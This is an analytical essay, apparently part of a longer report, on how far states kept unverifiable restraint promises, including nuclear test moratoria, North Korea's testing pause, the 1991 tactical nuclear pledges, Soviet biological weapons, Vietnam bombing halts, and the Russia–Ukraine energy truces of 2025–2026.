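The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, replied on 7 November that these tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing. He said the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being", but would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop as well. The Soviet Union then tested nothing for almost 34 months.

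Eisenhower's reply was close to generous tit-for-tat, since he let one violation pass but made it clear that he would not overlook many. The November tests may have been the end of a series that had overrun, in which case the Soviet Union would have stopped however he replied. But if Eisenhower had retaliated, the moratorium would probably have ended in its second week.

American aircraft could collect radioactive debris from tests in the air, so the Soviet Union could not have hidden those for long. Small underground tests were harder to detect, and American critics of the moratorium suspected that the Soviet Union was conducting them. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 includes none between November 1958 and September 1961.

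The American promise became vaguer as the talks dragged on. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would lapse at the end of the year. The United States considered itself free to test but would give notice first. In the meantime, it would continue weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation".

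That phrase covered secret work that a reader in Moscow could not have known about. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos carried out about three dozen hydronuclear experiments, in which the core of a bomb sustains a chain reaction for an instant and releases less energy than a pound of TNT. The American public learned of them only in the 1980s. Whether the experiments were lapses depends on what counts as a nuclear test, which the two governments had never agreed on.

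In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally, tested its first bomb six months later, which gave Moscow an excuse to resume. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. In about two months it set off more than fifty bombs, including the largest in history.

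A series of that size takes months to prepare. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July that he had decided to resume testing. The Soviet government therefore continued to appear to keep its promise after deciding to break it, as Germany did in January 1917.

An observer who counted months without a test would have grown steadily more confident until the day of the announcement. There had been a better clue in 1958. According to Time, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described a theory among Western experts that the Soviet Union had lost interest in a test ban because its scientists had learned, from talks with the Americans that summer, that they were well behind in nuclear weapons. A country that is behind gives up more by not testing, so it has more reason to start again.

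President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. But he apparently remained willing to rely on restraint that the United States could observe for itself. Two days after the first Soviet test, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere that would have needed no inspectors. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

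### The dispute over very small tests

What counts as a test is again in question. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had voluntary moratoria on testing since the 1990s. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion and allow inspectors to visit a suspected site, but it can't take effect until nine more states ratify it. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

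The organization that will administer the treaty already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT anywhere on Earth, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network's designers had aimed for 1,000 tons. Floyd expects the network to become more sensitive but says it will never detect explosions with yields near zero.

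The United States applies a strict standard. The State Department, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, defines a banned explosion as one that produces a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", however small. The experiments at Los Alamos in 1960 would violate that standard. The laboratories' current "subcritical" experiments comply with it because they blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting such a reaction.

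Arms control experts disagree about whether everyone accepts this standard. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), Jeffrey Lewis notes that the treaty does not define an explosion and suggests that Russia and China may think it permits small chain reactions. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that all the negotiating parties understood the ban in the strict sense. If Lewis is right, some of the alleged lapses are acts that Russia and China never meant to give up.

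American accusations against Russia have become firmer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports that in 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" not strictly keeping its moratorium. Two years later, the State Department dropped the "probably" and said Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield, according to the association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Russian government denies this. President Vladimir Putin said in late 2025 that Russia would keep its obligations until another country tested.

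In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following February, DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, said that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese violations. He also made the new accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese army had hidden its tests by "decoupling", exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

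The public evidence for the 2020 test is one faint signal. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which the State Department traced to China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. The department's Christopher Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring foundation, agreed that the wave pattern fits an explosion but thought a natural event was possible, because the signal was weak and came from a single station. Floyd's organization found two tiny events twelve seconds apart and said it could not tell what had caused them.

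Decoupling could explain such a weak signal, though it is difficult to do. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced a test's apparent size by a factor of 70. In rock, the factor would be 20 to 40, and China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite or other rock. On those figures, a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small at a site where they have records of earlier tests, but identifying the cause is harder.

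The signal was so faint that observers who began with different suspicions of China could all weigh it correctly and still disagree about it. American officials may also have secret evidence that makes their confidence reasonable. But they accused China just over three months after Trump ordered tests, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext for American testing.

Both accused governments have claimed more support from the monitoring network than its data can provide. The network can't identify explosions far below 500 tons, so it can't show whether a country has set one off. A Chinese Foreign Ministry release (2026) quotes China's ambassador in Vienna, who cited an early statement by Floyd as refuting the charge. *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, asserts that Floyd's organization confirmed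 Russia's compliance in 2019.

It makes more sense to judge the moratoria as two promises, one about large tests and one about very small ones. Outsiders would almost certainly have noticed a test of several kilotons, and they have noticed none by any of the five powers in thirty years. This is good evidence that the five have kept the first promise, but very weak evidence about whether they have avoided experiments with yields of a few tons or less.

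Tests small enough to hide also have less military value, though they have some. According to Liang's summary, the national academies' report concludes that tests under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple, low-yield bombs, and that tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its designs. Experiments just above the threshold for a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety and for checking computer codes.

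The United States has been trying to narrow the gap in two ways. It set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). It can do this without other states' agreement, but it would need China's agreement for the second, which is visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pressing China for these visits.

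### North Korea's half-kept moratorium

In April 2018, seven weeks before Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore, North Korea announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles and close its nuclear test site at Punggye-ri. By then it had tested six nuclear devices, and in 2017 it had flown three missiles that might be able to reach the United States. Kim said further tests were unnecessary because the work was complete.

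In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea would stop testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles. He promised nothing about shorter-range missiles, or about producing warheads and the material for them. In May the North Koreans blew up tunnels at their Punggye-ri nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists, but they invited no technical experts, so nobody outside the country could determine how much damage they had done.

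Outsiders could hardly have missed a nuclear or long-range missile test, which Kim Jong Un had promised to stop. Radars and satellites track long missile flights, and seismometers across the region detect nuclear tests at Punggye-ri. Outsiders could see much less of North Korea's production of nuclear material, which he had not promised to stop and which continued. Satellite images show whether a plant is running but give only a rough idea of how much it makes.

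After a second summit broke down in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea began launching short-range missiles again and fired more than twenty that year. United Nations resolutions forbade it to launch ballistic missiles of any range, but its own moratorium did not cover short-range ones. Trump played down the launches and pointed out that Kim had not promised him to stop them. Japan, which is much closer to North Korea, protested that the launches violated the resolutions.

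Both reactions were reasonable. The line between long and short range was clear and easy to check, as Schelling would have advised, and it also separated missiles that could reach American cities from those that could not. But a promise that covers only some weapons can protect one member of an alliance while leaving the others exposed. The moratorium could therefore be evidence of good intentions toward the United States without being evidence of good intentions toward Japan.

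At the end of 2019 Kim announced that he no longer felt bound by the moratorium, but North Korea flew no intercontinental missile for more than two years. In October 2020 it paraded a new one, much larger than any it had flown. In early 2022 it conducted launches that it said carried equipment for a satellite, but American officials announced that two of them had tested parts of the new missile. On 24 March North Korea openly launched an intercontinental missile, which reached an altitude of more than 6,000 kilometers.

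Kim's announcement was therefore a poor guide to the timing. The parade was probably a better one, since it showed that North Korea had something new to test and would gain by testing it. The quiet months are also weaker evidence of restraint. If the new missile was not ready to fly in 2020 or 2021, an opportunist would not have launched it either, so some of those months should not count as restraint.

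North Korea kept its moratorium on nuclear tests longer than its moratorium on missile tests. Satellite images in 2022 showed workers reopening a tunnel at Punggye-ri, and many governments expected a nuclear test. But NPR reported in February 2026 that the last full-scale nuclear test by any country was North Korea's in 2017. One plausible explanation is that a seventh test would have taught North Korea less than the first flights of a new missile did. Another is that China, its main trading partner, had strongly opposed the earlier nuclear tests. Nobody outside Kim's government can confirm either explanation.

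### Tactical nuclear weapons after 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. A coup in Moscow had failed five weeks earlier, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Bush said the United States would act whatever the Soviet Union did, and he invited Gorbachev to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded with his own promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, made more in January 1992.

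| Weapons | American pledge | Soviet and Russian pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines as well |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all and destroy many | Remove all and destroy a third of the sea-based ones |
| Warheads for air-defense missiles | None | Move to central storage and destroy half |
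| Other air-launched weapons | None | Destroy half |

These exchanges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, resembled the series of announced steps that Osgood had proposed. But he had wanted the adversary to be able to verify each step, which was not possible here. The presidents made their promises in speeches, and neither government defined exactly what "eliminate" or "withdraw" meant. The Americans could use satellites to count missile launchers but not the warheads in a bunker, so they relied on intelligence and on what Russian officials said.

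Russia claimed in 2018 that it had cut its tactical nuclear weapons by 75% and moved the rest to central storage. Western estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ran from about 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives two current estimates, one of up to 2,000 from the American military and a private one of 1,477. Even a stock of 2,000 would be at least 87% smaller than the 1991 stock. These numbers are rough, but the total has almost certainly fallen by more than Russia claimed. Russia would have retired many old warheads anyway.

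Russia's ground forces were supposed to give up every nuclear warhead. But Russian officers continued to talk publicly about training for nuclear strikes, and the army acquired a new short-range missile, the Iskander, that can carry a nuclear warhead. In 2005 a Russian general told the Americans he could not say that Russia would carry out all its pledges.

The American government has reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2020 it found that Russia was not keeping all its promises, because of its ground forces, although it thought Russia had probably made the reductions it had declared. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that about two years later, under a new administration, the government found Russia in compliance. The 2020 finding rested largely on statements Russian officers made between 1994 and the mid-2000s, so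 new evidence is unlikely to explain the whole change. Judgment about how much weight to give the ground forces exception probably mattered too.

DiNanno went much further in 2026. He said that the United States had kept its promises, and that Russia had failed to remove or destroy these weapons and had expanded its forces. The charge that Russia modernized them is well founded, but the rest is hard to reconcile with the estimates or with a State Department report from the same year. The Congressional Research Service quotes that report as finding no sign so far of a large-scale increase in warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that American commanders predicted a "significant" increase five years ago and that it has not happened.

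Russia most likely honored most of the bargain but kept the weapons it came to need. Its conventional army shrank after 1991 while NATO moved east, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Russia describes its tactical weapons as offsetting Western conventional superiority. The United States had less use for short-range weapons once Soviet troops were leaving central Europe, so it gave up little by destroying them. That may be changing, since DiNanno listed new theater-range nuclear forces among the steps the United States could now take.

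The pledges may still have been worthwhile for the United States. The warheads outside Russia, which had worried Bush most, were all back in Russia by mid-1992. A treaty with inspectors would have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after his speech.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no provision for routine inspection. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and was among the first to sign it. Within two years of signing, it began to greatly expand its secret biological weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

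The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969 and was destroying its stock. President Richard Nixon's government thought they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and Nixon told an aide that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Washington accepted a promise it could not check because it had little to lose if the promise was false. This helps explain why the treaty exists, which Coe and Vaynman's theory does not easily explain.

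For most of the next two decades, outsiders had only one visible sign, an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 that killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found their account plausible after questioning Soviet doctors. In the early 1990s, researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

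People who had worked in the program revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the convention failed to detect the violation because it relied too heavily on states' own reports. That is true, but inspectors might have struggled as well, because much of the equipment had legitimate uses and Biopreparat made real medicines and vaccines.

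According to several later accounts, Soviet scientists were told that the United States was cheating too. Good evidence supports a limited version of this claim. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that he had believed in a secret American program. He changed his mind in December 1991, after he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other work.

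The United States may have helped create this belief. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that around 1970 American intelligence used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the American biological weapons program was continuing. If he is right, the United States gave Moscow reason to doubt a promise that it was in fact keeping.

None of this establishes why Soviet leaders broke the treaty. What the scientists said is better evidence about them than about the government. Soviet leaders may have believed the reports, or they may have found it useful for their scientists to believe them. Military and scientific officials had their own reasons to want a large program, and people who worked on forbidden weapons have a motive to say afterward that they thought the other side was doing the same.

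Without verification, American compliance also failed to earn trust, because nobody in Moscow could tell a disused American laboratory from a hidden one. A single visit convinced Alibek that the Americans had kept their promise.

### Visibility, cost and usefulness

The visibility of a promise does not explain very well whether the state kept it. Several of these promises had parts that outsiders could see about equally well, but states kept some parts better than others.

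| Promise | What outsiders could see | What the state gave up by keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: no nuclear tests, 1958 | All but small underground tests | A great deal, if it was behind | Held for almost 34 months, then ended openly |
| North Korea: no nuclear tests | Nearly everything | Less, after six tests | No test reported since 2017 |
| North Korea: no intercontinental missile tests | Nearly everything | More, once it had a new missile | Held for almost four years, then ended openly |
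| Russia: cuts in naval and air-defense warheads | Very little | Fairly little | Large cuts, by most accounts |
| Russia: no nuclear warheads for ground forces | Very little | A good deal, as its army weakened | Probably broken, without any announcement |
| United States: no biological weapons | Very little | Little | Kept |
| Soviet Union: no biological weapons | Very little | A great deal, in its leaders' view | Broken secretly from the start |

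In three pairs of promises, both promises were about equally easy to check, but the one that required less sacrifice lasted longer. North Korea's two kinds of tests were both easy to see, yet it resumed only one. Russian navy and army warheads were both hard to count, and the American and Soviet biological weapons programs were about equally easy to hide.

How much a government loses by giving up the forbidden act is a better guide to whether it will comply than how useful the weapon is. Nuclear weapons are probably the most useful thing North Korea owns, but it could stop testing them without giving up any it had. American laboratories were in a similar position in 1992, after more than a thousand tests, while the Soviet Union still had a great deal to learn from testing in 1958.

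Adversaries learned of broken promises much sooner when the violation was visible. The Soviet Union and North Korea resumed testing openly, and their adversaries knew within days, but the Soviet biological weapons program ran for nearly twenty years before the West had solid proof. A government can therefore rely somewhat more safely on a promise if it would see a violation, even if it expects the other side to break the promise eventually, because it will have time to respond.

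Whether governments believed these promises depended only loosely on the evidence. Eisenhower gave the Soviet Union more time after it had tested twice, which carried little risk because he could see whether it tested again. Trump accepted North Korean launches of missiles that could not reach the United States. Nixon's government had hardly needed to believe the Soviet promise on biological weapons, and American findings about Russia's tactical weapons changed with the administration. In most of these cases, how much a false promise would harm the observer seems to have mattered at least as much as how likely it was to be false.

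In these cases, the sacrifices that states later reversed were the valuable ones. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build trust through restraint, because giving up something valuable is better evidence of sincerity than giving up something useless, as the Bayesian examples showed.

Four cases can't establish any of this firmly. The Soviet Union or Russia made three of the four promises, so the pattern may have more to do with Moscow than with the burden of keeping a promise. Hindsight also makes it easy to decide that a promise was burdensome once a government has broken it. Some evidence of the burden is independent, such as Dulles's 1958 account and the 2020 parade, but for the Russian ground forces most of it comes from the same officials whose statements suggest the breach.

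A deeper problem is that the table can include only cases that came to light. Historians know about the Soviet biological program because insiders talked and the Soviet state collapsed. A program that was never exposed would be missing, and so would most governments that kept their promise but were not believed. Iraq is an exception, because the 2003 invasion revealed that it had given up weapons its enemies thought it still had. The table therefore undercounts both broken and kept promises, and nobody knows which it undercounts more.

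## What have pauses in bombing and missile campaigns shown?

When a state promises to pause a bombing or missile campaign, its enemy usually learns within hours whether the attacks have stopped. A government can't hide an air raid from the people being bombed, though it can hide a germ laboratory for decades. The enemy is less likely to know why the attacks stopped, what orders were given, or how long the pause will last.

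### Thirty-seven days over North Vietnam

The United States began bombing North Vietnam steadily in March 1965, to make the North stop supporting the insurgency in the South. It dropped about 33,000 tons of bombs that year. The bombing stopped on 24 December for a Christmas truce, and President Lyndon Johnson kept extending the pause while his envoys toured foreign capitals looking for a response. He resumed the bombing on 31 January 1966, after 37 days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States dropped roughly four times as many tons of bombs in 1966 as in 1965.

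North Vietnam had promised nothing in return for the pause, so attacks in the South could not violate it. American officials still tracked the attacks to judge whether Hanoi was responding. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State* reported 1,133 incidents in the week from 26 December, the most the Saigon embassy had ever recorded. It also reported that about 1,000 northern soldiers entered the South on Christmas Day, but they must have set out well before the bombing stopped, so their arrival showed little about how Hanoi was responding. South Vietnam's prime minister, Nguyen Cao Ky, told the ambassador that the pause had sharply reduced defections from the guerrillas, but the ambassador's latest weekly figure showed a modest increase.

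Hanoi saw the pause differently, and on 3 February its foreign ministry released a long memorandum calling the American peace effort a "sham". It had some grounds for suspicion. American troops kept arriving during the pause, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had recommended a pause partly to prepare public opinion for a larger war if Hanoi didn't respond. When the Polish envoy Jerzy Michałowski visited Hanoi on 6 January, Ho Chi Minh told him that the Americans had sent their forces to Vietnam and now had to stop the invasion. *Mission Impossible?*, a historical account of the pause, also quotes Ho as saying he didn't want to be the victor and only wanted the Americans to leave. Someone who considers an attack wholly illegitimate, as Ho seems to have done, is unlikely to offer anything in return for suspending part of it.

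In *Reactions to Continuation or Termination of the Pause in Air Attacks* (1966), a secret memorandum of 19 January posted on the document site The Black Vault, American analysts considered what a longer pause would achieve. They thought that Hanoi, if it made an approach at all, would wait until what it judged to be the last moment before the bombing resumed. They also thought an indefinite extension would almost certainly encourage Hanoi to fight on, because it would assume that foreign and domestic pressure was constraining Johnson. If they were right, a longer pause would have been less convincing evidence of American good intentions.

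*The Unauthorized Diplomat* challenges the common view among historians that the pause was bound to fail. It examines the peace activist Staughton Lynd's conversations with North Vietnamese and insurgent representatives around that time. But even if Hanoi was more open than Washington believed, neither side had told the other what response would be enough.

### The understandings of October 1968

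By the summer of 1968 Johnson had confined the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam, and the two sides were talking in Paris. Washington wanted some restraint from Hanoi in return for a complete halt. In June Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that Hanoi could indicate this restraint "either directly or indirectly", according to The New Republic's *Impasse Paris*. American officials suggested that North Vietnam stop firing rockets at Saigon and leave the demilitarized zone along the border between North and South. According to a paper in the Nixon Library, the North Vietnamese would not discuss specific acts, but they accused the allies of violating the zone first and implied that it would return to normal if the allies stopped.

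In July 1968 the fighting died down. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, wanted to treat the lull as the restraint Washington had asked for. Johnson refused, and a new offensive began in August. The State Department's introduction to its published documents counts Johnson among the hardliners, who would not stop the bombing without a promise from Hanoi. The department's intelligence analysts had meanwhile concluded that Hanoi might accept limits in the zone and withdraw some forces, according to the National Security Archive's *The Search for Peace, April-December, 1968*. Nobody had announced the lull, so Johnson had little way of telling whether it was a signal or the enemy needed to regroup.

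Hanoi rejected anything called a condition, so the Americans described "facts of life" instead. On 11 October Harriman and his deputy, Cyrus Vance, explained that certain acts would make it impossible for the president to keep the bombing stopped. The CIA's *The Understandings on the Bombing Halt* (1970) gives the terms, which the Americans had stated at earlier meetings:

- no artillery, rocket or mortar fire from across or within the demilitarized zone
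- no troop movements from across or within it, and no threatening build-up nearby
- no indiscriminate attacks on major cities, meaning at least Saigon, Da Nang and Hue

The United States and North Vietnam signed nothing. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, officials told the Paris delegation that it needed no agreed minute, because false claims could be refuted "by the facts as they unfold". They offered only the assurance that no official American statement would use the word "conditional". The North Vietnamese replied that they understood the American position, but they did not say they agreed to it.

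The bombing stopped on 1 November. The CIA's account of the next few months shows how far the other side kept to these terms:

| Period | Demilitarized zone | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1968 | No figures given | Rockets hit Saigon on the eve of the halt |
| November 1968 to January 1969 | Dozens of incidents, but no major unit crossed for more than two months | No rockets on Saigon |
| Early February 1969 | Still mostly quiet | One light shelling of Hue |
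| From 23 February 1969 | Repeated shelling, and regiments moving through | All three cities shelled |
| Spring 1969 to late 1970 | Some movement, with no consistent pattern | Occasional shelling |

The CIA judged that Communist forces generally followed the rules for about three months, despite dozens of incidents. It had good reason to discount the incidents because some large northern units had moved far back from their usual positions above the zone, which is hard to explain as an accident or the result of an ammunition shortage.

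Rival explanations remained, however. Taylor's *Rolling Thunder Remembered 12 October 1968* reports the view of Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow that Hanoi was ready to negotiate, but also the view that it was exhausted and needed a break. The United States also gave up less than it seemed to. Taylor notes that the monsoon was about to make bombing less effective. The United States also sent many of the aircraft to bomb supply routes in Laos.

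The worst early dispute was over whether the halt covered reconnaissance flights, which the negotiators had deliberately left unclear. The United States promised to stop acts "involving the use of force", a phrase it chose so that it could keep flying reconnaissance planes over the North. Hanoi had demanded an end to "all other acts of war", which it said included those flights, but it did not press the point before the halt. On 11 November Vance protested about shelling from the zone, and the North Vietnamese replied by complaining about reconnaissance. They soon shot down a plane. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought the Americans were adding a demand after the fact, and the CIA later found no record that the negotiators had discussed what would happen if Hanoi fired on the flights.

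Johnson had warned publicly that he might resume the bombing. "We could be misled," he said, according to Time's *The Bombing Halt*. At a White House meeting on 14 October, quoted in Rolling Thunder Remembered, he had asked his advisers whether they agreed to resume if the enemy hit the cities or attacked across the demilitarized zone. But in another telegram to Paris that month, officials thought it impossible to say even roughly how long to wait before judging whether Hanoi was serious.

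After the shelling in February 1969, President Richard Nixon did not resume sustained bombing of the North. Instead, in March he began secretly bombing Communist bases in Cambodia. He resumed large-scale bombing of the North only in 1972, after its army invaded the South across the demilitarized zone. Washington had set a fairly clear test but was reluctant to apply the penalty, because resuming the bombing would have endangered the talks and angered many Americans.

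### Ukraine's energy truce of 2025

Russia had bombed Ukraine's power system every winter of the full-scale war, and Ukraine had hit Russian oil refineries with drones. On 18 March 2025, Vladimir Putin rejected Donald Trump's proposal for a full 30-day ceasefire but agreed to a narrower pause. DW (2025) first reported that the pause covered "energy and infrastructure", which could have included railways and ports. According to The Moscow Times (2025), Putin said he had ordered a halt to strikes on energy infrastructure.

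The Kremlin published a list of protected targets a week later. Meduza's *Kremlin publishes list of energy infrastructure covered under partial ceasefire* (2025) reports that the list included refineries, pipelines, fuel storage, power plants, substations and dams. The moratorium would last 30 days from 18 March, and either side could abandon it if the other violated it. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, counted the 30 days from 25 March. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether strikes in the first week were violations, and later about when the truce ended.

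Russia and Ukraine also disagreed about what the list should cover. According to LB.ua's *What was agreed in Riyadh* (2025), each had given American officials its own version, but the final list omitted Ukrainian gas infrastructure that Kyiv had proposed, without explanation. The Kremlin's text mentioned gas pipelines and storage but not gas production. Russia launched a large attack on 28 March, three days after the list appeared.

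ACLED (2025), an independent organization that records armed conflict, counted more than 20 strikes on energy sites by both sides combined in the first days after 18 March. Ukraine recorded eight Russian strikes between 18 and 25 March and more than 30 others by 16 April, according to its foreign ministry (Protz, 2025, *Russia has violated energy ceasefire over 30 times since 25 March*). That is a little over one a day in the first week and about 1.4 a day afterwards, so on Ukraine's own figures, Russian strikes did not become less frequent after the truce Ukraine recognized began on 25 March.

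The kind of strike changed, which these totals don't show. The Kyiv Independent's *There was no ceasefire* reports that Russia launched no massive combined missile and drone attacks on large energy facilities in this period, and mostly hit substations, gas networks and local generators. Ukraine stopped attacking refineries and fuel depots. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Violating Energy Ceasefire* (2025) reports that Russia still accused Ukraine of violations, including drone strikes that supposedly left thousands of people without power. The Kremlin later alleged daily attacks but offered little evidence.

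Even a visible attack can be hard to classify as a violation. In one disputed case, Russian artillery hit Kherson and left 67,000 people without electricity. A Ukrainian official told reporters that the shelling was apparently not aimed at the energy sector, but called it a clear violation. The shelling would have broken a promise not to damage the grid, but might not have broken a promise only not to target it.

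An outsider could have settled some of the other disputes, but no mediator took on that job. Mykhailo Honchar, a Ukrainian energy analyst, pointed out that the heat from a burning substation or oil tank is visible from space, so the United States could have used its satellites to check which claims were true.

Russia also gave up less than Ukraine, because winter was ending and strikes on heating and power do most harm in the cold months. The Atlantic Council's *Trump's energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin's war machine* argues that the timing favored the Kremlin. Russian refining, by contrast, had fallen by a quarter at the height of Ukraine's campaign. Russia said the truce had expired on 18 April, but its most intense strikes on the grid returned only in the autumn, which supports the view that it gave up little by holding back in the spring.

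### The halt of January 2026

The following winter, Russian strikes left hundreds of thousands of people in Kyiv without heating. On 29 January 2026 Trump announced that Putin had agreed to stop firing on the city for a week. Blann (2026), in *Trump says Putin agreed to temporary halt in energy attacks on Ukraine*, reported the next day that the terms were still unclear. There were at least three versions:

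| Who described it | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Attacks on Kyiv and other Ukrainian cities | For a week |
| Kremlin | Attacks on Kyiv, or on its energy sites | 1 February |
| Zelensky | Attacks on energy by both sides, without a formal truce | The next round of peace talks |

Zelensky said there were "almost" no strikes on the power grid during the halt (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Zelensky says ‘almost’ no Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid*, 2026). He also said that Russia had shifted to bombing roads and railways (Cyprus Mail, *Trump says Putin agreed to not fire on Kyiv for a week*, 2026). On 30 January, twenty drones hit a railway junction and effectively cut the city of Zaporizhzhia off from the rail network. Two days later, a drone struck a bus carrying miners and killed twelve people.

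OSW's *A sham “energy truce”. Day 1441 of the war* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, cites Ukrainian air force figures that put Russia's launches at 1,158 drones and 74 missiles between the evening of 27 January and the morning of 3 February. Russia launched 450 of the drones and 71 of the missiles on the last night, in a massive attack on power stations when the temperature was −25°C. Over the previous six days, it launched only three missiles but almost 120 drones a day. It hit energy sites on 28 and 29 January and on 2 February, mostly near the front or the border.

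Trump said that Putin's agreement had expired on 1 February, according to Chronicle.lu's *Russia pounds Ukrainian energy in diplomatic snub, Zelensky says* (2026). Russia had mostly kept its promise under the Kremlin's terms, but under Zelensky's it broke the promise a day before the talks.

The shortage of missiles that week is very weak evidence of restraint. Baev (2026), in *'Energy truce' could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal*, notes that Russia usually follows a massive attack with five or six days of smaller drone raids. The halt fits that pattern, so an observer should have expected a similar lull even without a promise. The drones are more informative. Russia kept flying them in large numbers but for several days mostly aimed them at targets other than the grid, so it could evidently redirect its forces when it wanted to. OSW suggests a reason why Russia may also have given up little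 by doing this, which is that the grid was already so badly damaged that it suffered a cascading failure on 31 January without a fresh attack.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, warned on 29 January that Russia could use the halt to stockpile missiles, according to Stezhensky, in *ISW warns Russia's energy truce could allow missile stockpiling*. After the attack, which used a record number of ballistic missiles, Zelensky accused Russia of having done so. The institute's warning is better evidence than his accusation because it came before the attack. But Russia always saves up missiles between large attacks, so the stockpile doesn't prove that it agreed to the halt for that purpose. Ukrinform's *Kremlin to present ‘energy truce' as concession in future negotiations* reports that the institute concluded after the attack that Russia had never meant to use the moratorium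 to reduce the violence. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, though Russia clearly didn't value the talks enough to wait another day or two.

### Truces that only Trump announced

Trump announced two more energy truces in the autumn of 2026. In September Russia and Ukraine had briefly spared each other's capitals while American envoys visited them, according to Mint's *Russia, Ukraine Trade Aerial Strikes After Trump's Claim of Truce*. Trump then declared that both had agreed to stop hitting energy targets. That night Russia struck energy sites and Ukraine struck a refinery at Syzran. Zelensky said he wanted a lasting halt, not one that would briefly lower fuel prices in Russia before that month's parliamentary elections.

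On 11 October Trump wrote that both sides had agreed to an energy truce, effective immediately. The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Zelensky had not known about it, and that American media later said Trump had meant a truce covering only refineries. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov would not say what the truce covered. Three days after the announcement, he told reporters that its scope was still undefined, according to Kommersant.

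A truce limited to refineries would have been lopsided. Ukraine has one refinery, which doesn't work, while Russia has dozens, as the Ukrainian magazine Focus points out.

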